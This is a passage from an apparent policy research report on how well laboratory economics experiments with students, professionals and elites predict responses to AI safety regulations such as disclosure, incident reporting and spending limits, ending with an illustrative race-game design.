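As with LLM agents, whether students respond to a rule as executives would matters more than whether they behave like executives without it. When an official is choosing between two rules, the main danger is that students' responses will lead the official to rank the rules in the wrong order. The table shows hypothetical results for students and two possible sets of results for executives in the same experiment.

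| Share who pay for the test | No rule | Disclosure rule | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| Executives, first possibility | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| Executives, second possibility | 50% | 55% | 70% |

Under the first possibility, executives always test more often than students, but the rules rank in the same order for both groups. Under the second, the two groups test equally often when there is no rule, but an official who relied on the students' results would choose the wrong rule.

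A group's average behavior can still affect how much it responds to a rule. If 95 percent of executives would pay for the test anyway, no rule could raise that share by more than 5 points, even if it had a much larger effect on students. A large gap between the two groups' averages is therefore a good reason to check whether their responses differ too.

### Students, the public and online volunteers

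Fréchette's *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* (2014) reviews experiments on unusual participants, including children, the elderly, professionals and rats. It concludes that different groups mostly respond to a change in the same direction, and that almost all the differences between them are in the size of the response.

One of his examples is a Dutch study by Huck and Müller in which people chose between gambles. People often choose inconsistently when the gambles are for imaginary millions of euros. When the researchers reduced the amounts to 25 euros or less, the rate of inconsistent choices fell by 28 percentage points in a representative sample of the public and by 31 points among students. But the public's rate was about 15 points higher than the students' whatever the amount. An experimenter who used only students would have badly underestimated how often the public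 chooses inconsistently, but would still have measured the effect of reducing the amounts quite well.

The same pattern appeared in a trust game in Zurich. One player could send money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. Students returned less than other residents at every amount, but both groups increased their returns at the same rate when they received more. The gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age and other characteristics.

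Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, gave the same survey to nearly all the undergraduates at one university, a representative sample of Americans, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website for small paid tasks. Participants' pay depended on their answers. The study found that students' behaviour sets bounds on the behaviour of the other groups, and that the relationships between different behaviours are similar in all three. Snowberg says in an article by the American Economic Association that the choice of participants matters to a researcher who wants an exact figure, such as how much people discount future income.

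Online volunteers aren't a cross-section of the public either. Snowberg and Yariv report in *Online Appendix for “Testing the Waters”* that 32 percent of MTurk workers had incomes below $20,000, compared with 17 percent of a representative sample. Only 1 percent of the MTurk workers were 65 or older, compared with 13 percent of the representative sample.

A more serious problem for comparing rules is that the groups outside the university gave noisier answers. In another Dutch study that Fréchette reviews, von Gaudecker and colleagues found that 35 percent of participants from the general public made at least one choice that contradicted their others, compared with 16 to 18 percent of students. Careless answers make a rule look weaker than it is. If a third of participants chose at random, a rule that raised testing by 20 points among the rest would appear to raise it by only 13. A wider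 sample is therefore not necessarily better, especially if the people in it are no more like AI executives than students are.

### Do professionals respond differently?

Lobbyists are a useful comparison for AI because their job is to tell officials things the officials can't easily check. *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment* (Potters and van Winden, 2000) compared 30 public affairs professionals with 142 Dutch students. In each round, a "sender" saw whether a disk was white or black and could pay to send a message about it to a "responder", who knew only that white was twice as likely as black. The message could be false. The responder then chose between two options. The sender always preferred the second, while the responder preferred it only if the disk was black.

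When the disk was black, both players gained if the sender said so and the responder believed it. When it was white, the sender was tempted to claim it was black. An AI company that tells a regulator its model is safe is in a similar position, since the regulator has to decide whether a company with a dangerous model would have said the same.

The researchers compared a message that cost 0.5 guilders with one that cost 1.5. They also adjusted the senders' other payoffs, so price was not quite the only difference. They multiplied all of the professionals' payoffs and costs by four to reflect their higher salaries.

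| | Professionals: cheap → expensive | Students: cheap → expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who sent a message when the disk was white | 52% → 34% | 55% → 37% |
| Senders who sent a message when the disk was black | 83% → 93% | 69% → 71% |
| Responders who chose the sender's preferred option after a message | 27% → 65% | 27% → 50% |

In the first row, where the sender had a reason to mislead, both groups cut back on messages by about 17 points when they became expensive. The clearest difference in averages is in the second row, where a message could help both sides and professionals were more likely to send one.

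The two groups look less alike in the third row, where the rise is 39 points among professionals and 23 among students. But only one session of ten professionals played the expensive version, so the professionals' 65 percent comes from five responders. One of them chose the sender's preferred option in every round, whether or not there was a message, and without that person the rise is 30 points. Potters and van Winden found no significant differences between the groups as responders, but with so few professionals they could easily have missed one.

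Three of the 15 professional senders always sent a message when the disk was black and never when it was white. Only 4 percent of students did this. Without these consistently honest players, most of the differences between professionals and students disappear. Potters and van Winden suggest that the three lobbyists were following a common rule of their profession, never to cheat or misinform, though most of the other professionals in the experiment did not follow it. There are so few frontier AI companies that one or two such people in senior positions could matter a great deal, and no sample of students would reveal whether they are there.

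The statistical evidence for these differences is fairly weak. An earlier version of the study, *The performance of professionals and students in an experimental study of lobbying* (Potters and van Winden), found no significant or systematic differences. The published version tests for differences in only one direction and counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10 percent of the time. Both versions support using students to study the direction of an effect.

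Experience can also make people respond more strongly. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2005), Haigh and List offered the same gambles to students and to traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, and varied how often participants saw their results. People tend to bet less when they see every result separately, because they notice each loss. This affected the traders more than the students, so an experiment with students alone would have found the right direction but underestimated the effect on traders.

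Professionals may do especially well when the game copies their work. *Experientia docet* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2008) found that professional footballers played very close to the theoretical prediction in a game modelled on penalty kicks, much closer than students did. *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (Levitt, List and Reiley, 2010) tested poker, bridge and football professionals and found little sign that their experience carried over to the laboratory. People may need familiar surroundings to use what they know, so experts' failure to show a skill in an abstract game doesn't prove that they lack it.

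Of the professionals researchers have compared with students, software developers are probably the most similar to the staff of an AI company. Feitelson reviewed many such comparisons in software engineering and concluded that singling out students as a group is counterproductive. But that research mostly concerns how well people do technical work, not how they react to a regulator.

### Do political elites respond like the public?

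Political scientists have more data on this question. Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected experiments run on both ordinary people and elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and compared how the two groups responded to 162 treatments. About eight of the 162 comparisons would look significant by chance even if the groups responded identically, so he corrected for the number of comparisons. After the correction, only 19 of the responses, or 12 percent, differed significantly.

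Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the calculation but questioned how much we can learn from it, because many of the treatments may not have affected anyone. If a leaflet changes neither politicians' minds nor voters', the two groups appear to respond identically only because neither responded at all.

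They removed 23 unsuitable comparisons, such as those where the treatment was only a placebo, and combined similar ones from the same study. The share of significant differences rose to 23 percent. It was 43 percent among the 28 treatments that had a significant effect on the public, and 63 percent among the 30 that had a significant effect on elites.

These last two figures probably exaggerate the differences. In a small sample, an effect is more likely to reach significance if chance has inflated it, and an inflated effect in one group will also look different from the effect in the other. Guntermann and Lenz consider the numbers too small for strong conclusions. Elites and the public might respond alike to most treatments, but Kertzer's 12 percent is much weaker evidence of this than it seems.

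Such differences are hard to detect. Suppose 200 students and 50 executives take part in an experiment, with half of each group under a disclosure rule, and the rule raises testing from 50 to 70 percent among the students. The margin of error for the difference between the rule's effects on the two groups is about 30 percentage points. Even if the rule had no effect on executives, the experiment would usually fail to show that they responded differently from students.

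Seniority doesn't seem to make people more restrained either. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Bram found that all three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. So it isn't safe to assume that executives would resist a temptation that students gave in to.

### What changes when people decide in teams?

Participants who decide alone may represent a company less well than participants who lack business experience. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews experiments that compared groups with individuals. Groups made fewer reasoning errors and acted more as standard economic theory predicts, so they were also more selfish in games where trust would have left everyone better off.

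Teams may also respond differently from individuals to a change in the rules. Cooper and Kagel (2005), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, studied a game in which an established firm tries to keep out a newcomer by setting a price that suggests its costs are low. Teams of two played more strategically than individuals, and the gap was most striking after the researchers changed the payoffs so that a different strategy became best. Teams then played more strategically than people new to the game, while individuals played less strategically than those beginners, as though their old habits got in the way.

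A new regulation changes the payoffs, and individuals in an experiment may take longer than a company to work out how to profit from it. In the AI race game, for example, a player could beat an always-safe rival by choosing Unsafe just once, at little risk. Two people talking it over are more likely to spot this than one person with a few minutes to think. Experiments on individuals could therefore overstate how well a rule with a loophole works.

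Teams in a laboratory are still much simpler than companies. Two students who share a prize have the same interests, whereas a company's safety staff may disagree with its sales staff, and the chief executive can overrule them both. An experimenter could reproduce some of this by paying one team member for safe products and another for sales, then varying who makes the final decision. This would be expensive, because every member must be paid but each team counts as only one result.

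### Which behaviours change when people are paid more?

In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999), Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much participants could earn from good decisions. Higher pay most often made no difference to average performance, although it usually made results less variable. It often improved performance in tasks where more effort leads to a better answer, such as judgements that benefit from careful attention. It also tended to make people less generous and less willing to take risks. No replicated study eliminated irrational behaviour simply by paying more.

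Most of those payments were still small compared with a salary. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) tested much larger sums in villages in north-east India. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People in many countries refuse unfair offers, giving up money to punish a stranger. The researchers raised the sum from 20 rupees to 20,000, more than half a year's wages for many of the villagers. They worded the instructions to encourage low offers so that they would have enough of them to study. As the sum grew, people became less likely to refuse the same unfair share, and at 20,000 rupees hardly anyone refused.

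Higher stakes did much less to reduce reasoning errors. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested 1,236 students in Nairobi for four well-known errors: ignoring how common something is when interpreting evidence, letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, reasoning badly about hypothetical cases, and trusting a first intuition that is wrong. Some students could earn nothing for a correct answer, others a normal laboratory payment, and others 100 times as much, which was more than a month's income. The students with the most at stake took 40 percent longer to answer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all, and none of the errors came close to disappearing.

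These results suggest which findings about AI rules are most likely to depend on the small payments used in experiments. In the Swedish and Italian cartel experiment, some players reported a partner who had undercut them, even though reporting cost them as much as it cost the partner. That resembles refusing an unfair offer, and companies with billions at stake would probably do it less. Some of the deterrence in such an experiment could therefore disappear outside the laboratory. The tendency to overlook what a company leaves out of its disclosures looks more like a reasoning error, so it is more likely to persist when the stakes are high.

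High payments also help when mistakes would otherwise cost participants too little to matter. In the Massachusetts experiment on reporting accidents, choosing the wrong level of risk cost students about 8 cents on average. Multiplying every payment by 100 would raise that to $8, which students might take more seriously, but an experiment that cost $3,000 would then cost $300,000. Researchers can save money by paying only a few participants, chosen by lottery, but this also reduces the average value of each decision.

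### What larger payments cannot fix

Experimenters can't impose very large losses on participants, although they can offer very large gains. When experiments include losses, researchers normally give participants some money first and make sure nobody can lose more than that. Von Gaudecker and colleagues did this in the Netherlands.

Suppose a safety test costs £2, and an untested product has a 5 percent chance of an accident that does £100 of damage. Someone who had to pay for all the damage would lose £5 on average by skipping the test, so the test is worth buying. A participant who has only £10 would lose at most £10, or 50 pence on average, and does better by skipping it. Multiplying every amount by 1,000 wouldn't change this, because the participant would then lose £500 on average by skipping a £2,000 test.

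Companies' losses are limited too. If an AI system caused damage that exceeded everything its developer owned, the company would go bankrupt and its shareholders would not pay the rest. Limiting participants' losses is therefore realistic, provided the limit is the right size. If the experiment represents a company worth 20 times the damage from a likely accident, participants should be able to lose many times that damage, but if it represents a catastrophe that exceeds the company's worth, their losses should stop short of the full damage.

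Losses feel more real when people risk money they have earned. Participants could work for an hour, receive their wages, and return a week later to make decisions that put them at risk. They might then treat the money as their own instead of as a windfall from the experimenter. They still couldn't lose more than they had brought. People who dislike losing money would also be more likely to stay away, so those who took part would be unusually willing to take risks.

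Career and ownership incentives are a separate difficulty because they depend on how pay varies with results, as well as on the amount. Suppose a company earns 85 tokens if it tests its product. If it skips the test, it has an 80 percent chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 80, so it should test. But if its manager receives a bonus equal to whatever the company earns above 80, she gets 5 tokens by testing and an average of 16 by skipping the test, because she shares in the gain and escapes most of the loss.

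Share options at an AI company can have this effect, and an experimenter can reproduce it by paying participants the way the manager is paid. Comparing these participants with others who receive a fixed share of the company's earnings would show whether a rule works under both kinds of pay. An afternoon in a laboratory can't reproduce years of working towards a release, or the fear that a reputation for caution or recklessness will end a career.

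### Can an experiment include harm to other people?

No experimenter could or should stage the deaths and enormous damage that the state laws on frontier AI are meant to prevent. In most experiments that include victims, such as Ioannidis's study of whistleblowing, the harm is that other participants lose money.

Researchers have occasionally used more serious harm. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered German students money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were no longer needed for research and would have been killed without the experiment, so students who refused the money saved a mouse. When students decided alone, 46 percent agreed to let the mouse die for €10 or less. When they traded in a market with many buyers and sellers, about 76 percent did. The experiment shows that changing institutions can affect how people treat a third party even when the harm is real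 and permanent. This harm is also roughly the most that an ethics committee might accept.

A donation to a real charity is easier to justify. The experimenter could set aside $100 for disaster relief in each participant's name and cancel the donation if the participant's product has an accident. Fréchette describes a study in which Carpenter, Connolly and Myers used a related method. People in Vermont divided $100 between themselves and a charity of their choice, with a 10 percent chance that the researchers would carry out the decision. Older people kept less for themselves, but being a student made no consistent difference. An experiment on harm should include participants of different ages, since most executives are older than most students.

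Cancelling a donation is still a mild substitute for hurting someone. Participants may feel that they failed to help rather than caused harm, and those who don't care about the charity will ignore the loss. The experimenter could test whether the size of the loss matters by randomly setting the donation at $10, $100 or $1,000. If a disclosure rule increased testing by about the same amount at every level, its effect would at least not be specific to one of those sums. Extending the result from a lost $1,000 to the deaths of 50 people would still require judgement.

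Rare disasters are also hard to study in an experiment. If 300 participants made 20 decisions each and every decision carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the experimenter should expect 0.6 disasters in the whole study. Almost nobody would experience one, so participants' behaviour would depend on how they understood a very small number in the instructions. Executives aren't given a number, so they have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from ambiguous tests, and they may disagree by a factor of 100.

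### Recruiting AI company staff and regulators

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the 2026 open letter on automated AI development, so it might be possible to recruit a few dozen as participants. But the signatories probably care more about safety than their colleagues do. Employees would also guess what the experiment was about and might try to influence the result. They have much more reason to do this than students, because the rule could one day apply to their employer.

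Promising staff that their employer will never see their choices would encourage honesty, but it would also remove the career pressure that made them worth recruiting. They would still know the industry. Fréchette warns that professionals sometimes behave as if they were at work even when the experiment differs from their job. This habit could be useful in a test of AI rules, provided the researchers asked participants afterwards what they had assumed.

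He also lists cost, availability and the difficulty of repeating a study among the drawbacks of using professionals. Repetition matters because small details can change a result. When Charness and colleagues added a simple table of payoffs to the instructions of a well-known game between managers and employees, participants became much less generous, which suggests that some of the earlier generosity was due to confusion. Researchers can discover such effects by running many versions of a study with students, but there could be too few AI executives to do the same with them.

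A more practical plan is to develop the experiment with students and then repeat only the most important comparison with professionals. Potters and van Winden recruited their lobbyists at two conferences and needed an hour of their time, and researchers could recruit at an AI conference in the same way. Thirty professionals would be too few to show that the two groups respond equally, but they could reveal a strategy that no student had used or a misunderstanding of the rule that only professionals would share.

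Professionals should also play roles that match their work. Lobbyists, whose job is to persuade officials, differed from students mainly when sending messages rather than judging them. Existing regulators and safety inspectors would be most useful receiving reports and deciding what to investigate. They are easier to recruit than AI executives, and their behaviour could determine whether a reporting rule works, as the prosecutors' reactions did in the experiment on whistleblower protection.

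## When does a laboratory finding carry over to a real rule?

Even the right participants can behave differently outside the laboratory. The economist John List brought experienced sports-card dealers into a laboratory to sell real baseball cards. Buyers who offered more received better cards, although nothing obliged the dealers to be fair. He then sent buyers to dealers' stalls at a card show, where the dealers didn't know anyone was studying them. These dealers gave better cards for higher offers only when the buyer could have the card's quality checked and might buy from them again.

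### Levitt and List's case

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, use such comparisons to warn against extending laboratory results to markets. They describe the satisfaction a person gets from an action, a, as

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

In Levitt and List's model, people consider both an action's effect on their wealth and its moral cost or benefit. Both depend on the stakes, but the moral cost or benefit also depends on how strongly society disapproves of the action and how closely other people are watching. In a laboratory, the stakes are small, the experimenter records every choice, and everyone has volunteered. Levitt and List therefore expect people to seem kinder and more honest there than in most markets.

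Several studies compare how the same people, or the same kind of people, behave inside and outside the laboratory. Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier found that people who had never given to certain charities gave 60 percent of their money to those charities in a laboratory experiment. In another study, students were reluctant to impose costs on each other in a laboratory game, but students from the same population were not reluctant when the researchers took them to a restaurant.

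Scrutiny in the laboratory is a particular problem when testing a disclosure rule, because the rule itself works partly by letting more people watch. In one experiment that Levitt and List cite, 46 percent of participants gave a stranger at least $3 out of $10 under normal conditions, but only 16 percent did when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. Later experiments cast doubt on that result.

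Suppose 40 percent of people would pay for a safety test if nobody could see their choice, 60 percent if only an experimenter could, and 65 percent if the public could too. Researchers in a typical experiment would compare the last two groups and find that disclosure adds 5 points, although moving from complete secrecy to publicity adds 25. They could measure the full difference by making choices in the group without the disclosure rule anonymous even to themselves. But a real company is never completely unobserved, since its own staff know which tests it skipped, so the effect of a real rule probably lies between 5 and 25 points.

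Levitt and List also accept that people can behave worse in the laboratory than they do elsewhere. Someone making a decision on television faces more scrutiny than a volunteer at a computer, and a frontier developer that journalists and prosecutors are already investigating might too. Their critique therefore gives reasons to expect behavior to differ outside the laboratory, but we can't always tell from it in which direction.

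### Camerer's reply

Colin Camerer, an experimental economist at Caltech, replied that these features of the laboratory matter less than Levitt and List suggest. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarises his argument. Camerer compared estimates of how much people dislike losses and how strongly they prefer immediate rewards. Laboratory estimates differed from field estimates by about as much as two laboratory estimates or two field estimates differed from each other, so a gap of that size is not by itself evidence against the laboratory.

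Camerer also argued that researchers can change an experiment to match a particular setting, and that no evidence shows the results of such purpose-built experiments failing to carry over. That lack of evidence is less reassuring if few researchers have looked for such failures. Responding to Camerer in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List conclude that economists can't say anything strong about whether laboratory results carry over until they have run more field experiments that bridge the laboratory and the field.

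Researchers testing AI rules cannot use Camerer's other defence of experiments. He distinguishes a scientific view, in which researchers use experiments to find general principles and need not predict behaviour in any particular place, from a policy view, in which external validity is crucial. Comparing disclosure, reporting and spending rules clearly belongs to the policy view. It is also difficult to match an experiment to the real setting for a spending limit, because no developer has ever worked under one.

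The two camps have moved closer. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026), one of the original critics, argues that laboratory and field experiments measure different things and that economists need both. A laboratory can isolate a cause, while a field experiment measures the effect in a particular market, on people going about their normal business. He still warns officials against treating the two kinds of evidence as interchangeable. His example is a laboratory study in which people give much more when giving becomes cheaper, which may not show what would happen if a government introduced tax breaks for donations.

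### Does the direction survive if the size does not?

Kessler and Vesterlund think much of this debate wrongly focuses on whether the size of an effect carries over from the laboratory. Few experimenters expect it to, and most want to know only the effect's direction. Levitt and List themselves wrote that the direction of a laboratory finding is likely to generalise even when its size does not.

Suppose an outcome Y depends on the rule, X₁, and on other factors, X₂ to X_N. The size of the rule's effect carries over only if it doesn't depend on the other factors and each additional unit of X₁ changes Y by the same amount. The condition for the direction to carry over is weaker. More of X₁ must always move Y in the same direction, and the differences between laboratory and field must not reverse that direction. For example, doubling a penalty might raise reporting by 20 points among students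 and 3 points among companies, in which case the direction carries over even though the size does not.

But a government choosing between rules needs to know more than the direction of each rule's effect. In the hypothetical comparison of students and executives, both rules increased testing in both groups, but the rule that increased it more among students could still increase it less among executives.

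Laboratory rankings have reversed in the field. Theory and experiments both found that charities would raise more from all-pay auctions than from other fundraising methods, but two field studies found that they raised less. The models and experiments had assumed that everyone would take part, but many real donors stayed away. The laboratory contests on spending limits have a similar weakness, because participants can bid nothing but have no option equivalent to moving a company abroad or stopping frontier model development.

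The second reversal concerned speed. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it. Laboratory experiments found that these auctions raised less than sealed bids, while a field study by David Lucking-Reiley found the opposite. The price fell by 0.75 to 2 percent of its maximum every second in the laboratory, compared with about 5 percent a day in the field. Elena Katok and Anthony Kwasnica then reproduced both rankings in a laboratory by changing only how fast the price fell. An experiment that shortens a 48-hour reporting deadline to two minutes could mislead in the same way, because a real company would have time to consult its lawyers.

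Kessler and Vesterlund attribute these reversals to experiments that left out an important feature of the setting. They see no evidence that scrutiny, stakes or other general features of laboratories have reversed an effect. This is a fair defence of the method, but it is less reassuring to an official who has one experiment and doesn't know what it left out.

They also argue that an idea that fails in a simple, controlled setting is unlikely to succeed in a complicated one. That seems too strong for disclosure rules. Publishing a safety framework may work mainly because a journalist, an insurer or a worried employee reads it, and an experiment without such readers could show no effect even if the law would have one.

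### What can tax experiments tell us?

Tax compliance is the closest regulatory test of whether laboratory findings carry over. A taxpayer knows their own income and has to declare it to an authority that checks only some returns. A developer that has to report its incidents is in much the same position. Experimenters reproduce the taxpayer's situation by giving participants an income, asking them to declare it, and fining them if an audit shows they underreported.

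In *On the External Validity of Laboratory Tax Compliance Experiments*, Alm, Bloomquist and McKee (2015) compared behaviour inside and outside the laboratory, and students with other participants. The patterns in the laboratory matched those of people making a similar decision in ordinary life. In an earlier summary published by the US tax authority, Alm and colleagues describe the responses of students and non-students as similar in direction and size.

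This is encouraging evidence for testing a reporting rule, but it concerns a mature system that millions of people know. The words "income" and "audit" mean much the same in the laboratory as outside it, whereas developers and regulators still argue about what counts as an AI incident. Similar behaviour in the two settings also doesn't show that a new rule would have the same effect in both. People might declare 80 percent of their income in each setting but react differently when the authority doubles its audits.

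Even among laboratory experiments, that reaction can depend on small details. For example, audit rates and fines have a stronger effect when participants declare the tax they owe than when they declare their income. An experiment on AI incidents should therefore copy the form that companies will fill in. Nobody can yet repeat Alm and colleagues' comparison for AI, because California has not published its first count of incidents.

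### How the mix of situations changes the result

A rule may have different effects in different situations, and a laboratory may contain those situations in the wrong proportions. Statisticians call the correction for this transporting an effect. If τ(z) is the effect of the rule in situations of type z, and p(z) is the share of real situations that are of that type, then

effect in the field = Σ p(z) × τ(z),

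where Σ means adding up over all the types.

In a hypothetical experiment on races between two AI companies, a disclosure rule cuts unsafe choices by 10 percentage points when the companies are close. It raises them by 5 points when one company is far ahead, perhaps because the follower sees how far behind it is and gambles. If a share p of races are close, the average change in unsafe choices is −10p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 15p, percentage points.

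| Share of real races that are close | Average effect on unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 90% | −8.5 points |
| 50% | −2.5 points |
| 33% | 0 |
| 20% | +2 points |

An experimenter who made half the races close would report a modest benefit. The same data imply a large benefit in an industry of near equals and some harm in an industry with a clear leader. The official only needs to know whether the share of close races is above or below a third. These figures are invented, and some theory suggests the opposite pattern. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning a rival's capability is most dangerous when the two are close.

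Reweighting the results doesn't make them more precise. If each of the two effects has a margin of error of 8 points, their weighted average has a margin of about 7 points when 90 percent of races are close, so the benefit of 8.5 points is just distinguishable from zero. When 20 percent of races are close, the margin is nearly 7 points, so the estimated harm of 2 points could easily be a benefit.

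Those margins cover only chance differences in who took part. List describes a project by Christoph Huber and colleagues that randomly assigned thousands of people to different research designs, all testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the usual sampling error. A related analysis by Felix Holzmeister and colleagues found that allowing for differences in participants, designs and methods of analysis roughly doubles the margin of error. Doubling the margin here, to about 14 points, would make even the −8.5-point result for an industry of near equals uncertain.

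### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the effect within each type of race is the same in the laboratory and in the field. Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman's *Elements of External Validity* (2023) divides the ways in which this can fail into four dimensions:

- **Population:** volunteers and executives in equally close races must respond alike, or differ only in ways that the researcher has measured and adjusted for.
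- **Treatment:** the rule in the laboratory must work like the legal one. A computer that reveals every skipped test is a different treatment from a summary in the company's own words.
- **Outcome:** what the experiment counts must stand in for what the government cares about. Skipping a test in a game is some distance from releasing a dangerous model.
- **Context:** the country, the period and the surrounding laws must not change the effect, unless the researcher has allowed for them.

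Weights can correct only for differences that the researcher has measured, and they can't show what happens in a type of situation the experiment left out. Suppose that 30 percent of real races are against a foreign company that the rule doesn't cover, and that the effect in those races could be anything from −20 to +20 points. If 90 percent of the remaining races are close, the overall effect is between −12 and 0 points.

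The rule may also change the proportion of races that are close. In the example, suppose companies make unsafe choices 60 percent of the time in close races and 40 percent in uneven ones before the rule, and 50 and 45 percent afterwards. With equal numbers of each, unsafe choices fall from 50 to 47.5 percent. But if published test results help followers catch up, so that 80 percent of races become close, the new average is 49 percent and more than half of the benefit is lost. Researchers therefore have to sort races by how close they were before the rule, and measure separately whether the rule makes races closer.

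Egami and Hartman also distinguish between carrying over an effect's size and carrying over only its sign, much as Kessler and Vesterlund do. Carrying over only the sign requires weaker assumptions about all four dimensions. But as the table shows, a change in the mix alone can reverse the sign.

### What reweighting cannot repair

If a regulator enforces a rule less strictly than the experiment did, the treatment itself is different, and researchers have to test the weaker enforcement directly. Suppose the experiment audited half of all reports, but the regulator has staff to audit only 5 percent. Reweighting the original participants won't show what happens at the lower rate, but adding a group with a 5 percent chance of an audit might.

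Lobbying is harder to include in an experiment because it affects which rule becomes law. Companies have the most reason to fight the rules that would constrain them most. If one rule cuts unsafe choices by 10 points in the laboratory and another by 6, companies may focus on weakening the stronger one. If amendments then halve its effect to 5 points, the 6-point rule would have been the better bill to introduce, if it passed unchanged.

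Companies also adapt over years, while most experiments last about an hour. Levitt and List cite an experiment by Uri Gneezy and List in which workers who received a surprise pay rise worked considerably harder for the first few hours and no harder after that. They also describe American airline pilots, whose flights ran late more often in the first week after a pay cut and then returned to normal. A company's first reaction to a disclosure rule could also fade once the publicity dies down, or it could grow if the company hires safety staff who argue for more tests. Bringing participants back every week for two months would reveal some of these changes, but not whether a company would set up a subsidiary outside the rule's reach.

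Other effects appear only when a rule covers the whole industry. In a laboratory contest, a limit on one pair of players does not affect the other pairs. A limit on all the largest AI developers would reduce demand for chips and make them cheaper for smaller developers and for companies abroad. An experimenter could build a chip market shared by all participants in a session, but the result would depend on how many chips the experimenter supplied.

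A controlled comparison can still be useful despite these limits. Giberson, in *Applying Experimental Economics to Policy Design is Not About Duplicating Real World Conditions*, points out that economists don't expect a theory to reproduce every detail of a market either, only to isolate something important. But it is hard for a legislature to decide how much to do based on such a result.

### How much evidence should a legislature require?

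Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own products. Casper and colleagues would therefore begin with rules that make risks easier to study, such as incident reporting and independent risk assessments.

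*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, puts more emphasis on using evidence to guide policy, but it also calls for policy that produces evidence. It supports testing before release, more openness about safety practices, monitoring of harm after release, and protection for outside researchers. So both papers favour some disclosure and reporting before anyone has proved that these make developers safer. They leave more room for disagreement about burdensome restrictions such as a spending limit.

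Suppose an official thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a rule would make developers safer. A laboratory experiment has a 70 percent chance of a favourable result if the rule would work in the field, and a 40 percent chance if it would not. A favourable result raises the official's confidence to 72 percent, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 43 percent. Whether either result should affect the decision depends on whether it is worse to adopt a rule that fails or to reject one that would work.

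| Cost of adopting a bad rule, compared with missing a good one | Confidence needed to adopt | Before the experiment (60%) | Favourable result (72%) | Unfavourable result (43%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third as much | 25% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| The same | 50% | Adopt | Adopt | Don't adopt |
| Four times as much | 80% | Don't adopt | Don't adopt | Don't adopt |

Basic reporting duties belong in the top row under Casper and colleagues' argument, because they cost fairly little and the government is uninformed without them. A disappointing experiment shouldn't prevent their adoption, but it could still improve the wording of the form or the size of the penalty. A strict spending limit might belong in the bottom row, where an experiment this unreliable can't justify adoption. If experiments predicted real-world results better, giving favourable results 95 percent of the time for rules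 that work and 10 percent for rules that don't, the same favourable result would raise confidence in the rule to 93 percent and justify adopting even the expensive one.

Under the approach Bommasani and colleagues favour, a promising result that is too weak to justify a rule would be a reason to collect better evidence. *Economic Experiments for Policy Analysis and Program Design* (Higgins, Hellerstein and colleagues, 2017), a guide for American farm officials, recommends laboratory tests for policies that have no field data, followed by field pilots of those that do well. The US Department of Agriculture has also run randomised trials within its existing programmes. In one, customised letters to landowners led to one extra offer from them to rejoin a conservation scheme for every $41 spent on printing and postage.

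An AI regulator has too few companies to copy that trial, but it could randomly choose which incident reports to inspect closely, or which of two forms a company uses each quarter. A spending limit is much harder to pilot, because limiting one developer but not its rivals would mostly measure the harm of being the only company with a limit.

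## How should a comparison of the three rules be designed?

None of the experiments described so far tested disclosure, reporting and a spending limit in the same game. A legislature couldn't determine which rule works best by comparing their results, because the participants, payments and penalties all differed. The design below shows how one experiment could compare all three. Its numbers are invented, and researchers would need to adjust them after a pilot.

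### An illustrative experiment

Participants play in groups of three. Two of them run rival companies, and the third is a bystander who represents the public. Races end at random, as in the 2026 race experiment, and last nine rounds on average. In every round, each company divides 10 tokens between speed and safety.

- Each token spent on speed moves the company forward one step and earns it 1 token.
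- A company that spends s tokens on speed has an accident in that round with probability s² ÷ 400. This is 25 percent at 10 tokens and about 6 percent at 5.
- An accident costs the company 10 tokens and the bystander 30.
- When the race ends, one company wins 50 tokens. Its chance of winning is its share of all the steps taken, so nobody can secure the prize with a single unsafe move.

Leaving aside the prize, a company that spends s tokens on speed earns s − s²/40 per round on average, so it earns the most by spending all 10 tokens on speed. With the bystander's losses included, the total is s − s²/10, which is highest at 5 tokens. The researchers can therefore count every speed token beyond the fifth as unsafe.

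Companies' choices are hidden by default. Neither company sees how the other divides its budget, how far it has progressed or whether it has had an accident. A company may volunteer a statement about its spending, as AI developers did before the state laws, but nobody checks it. The bystander starts each race with 300 tokens. They see their own losses but not who caused them. In any round, the bystander can pay 2 tokens to boycott one company, which costs that company 10 tokens.

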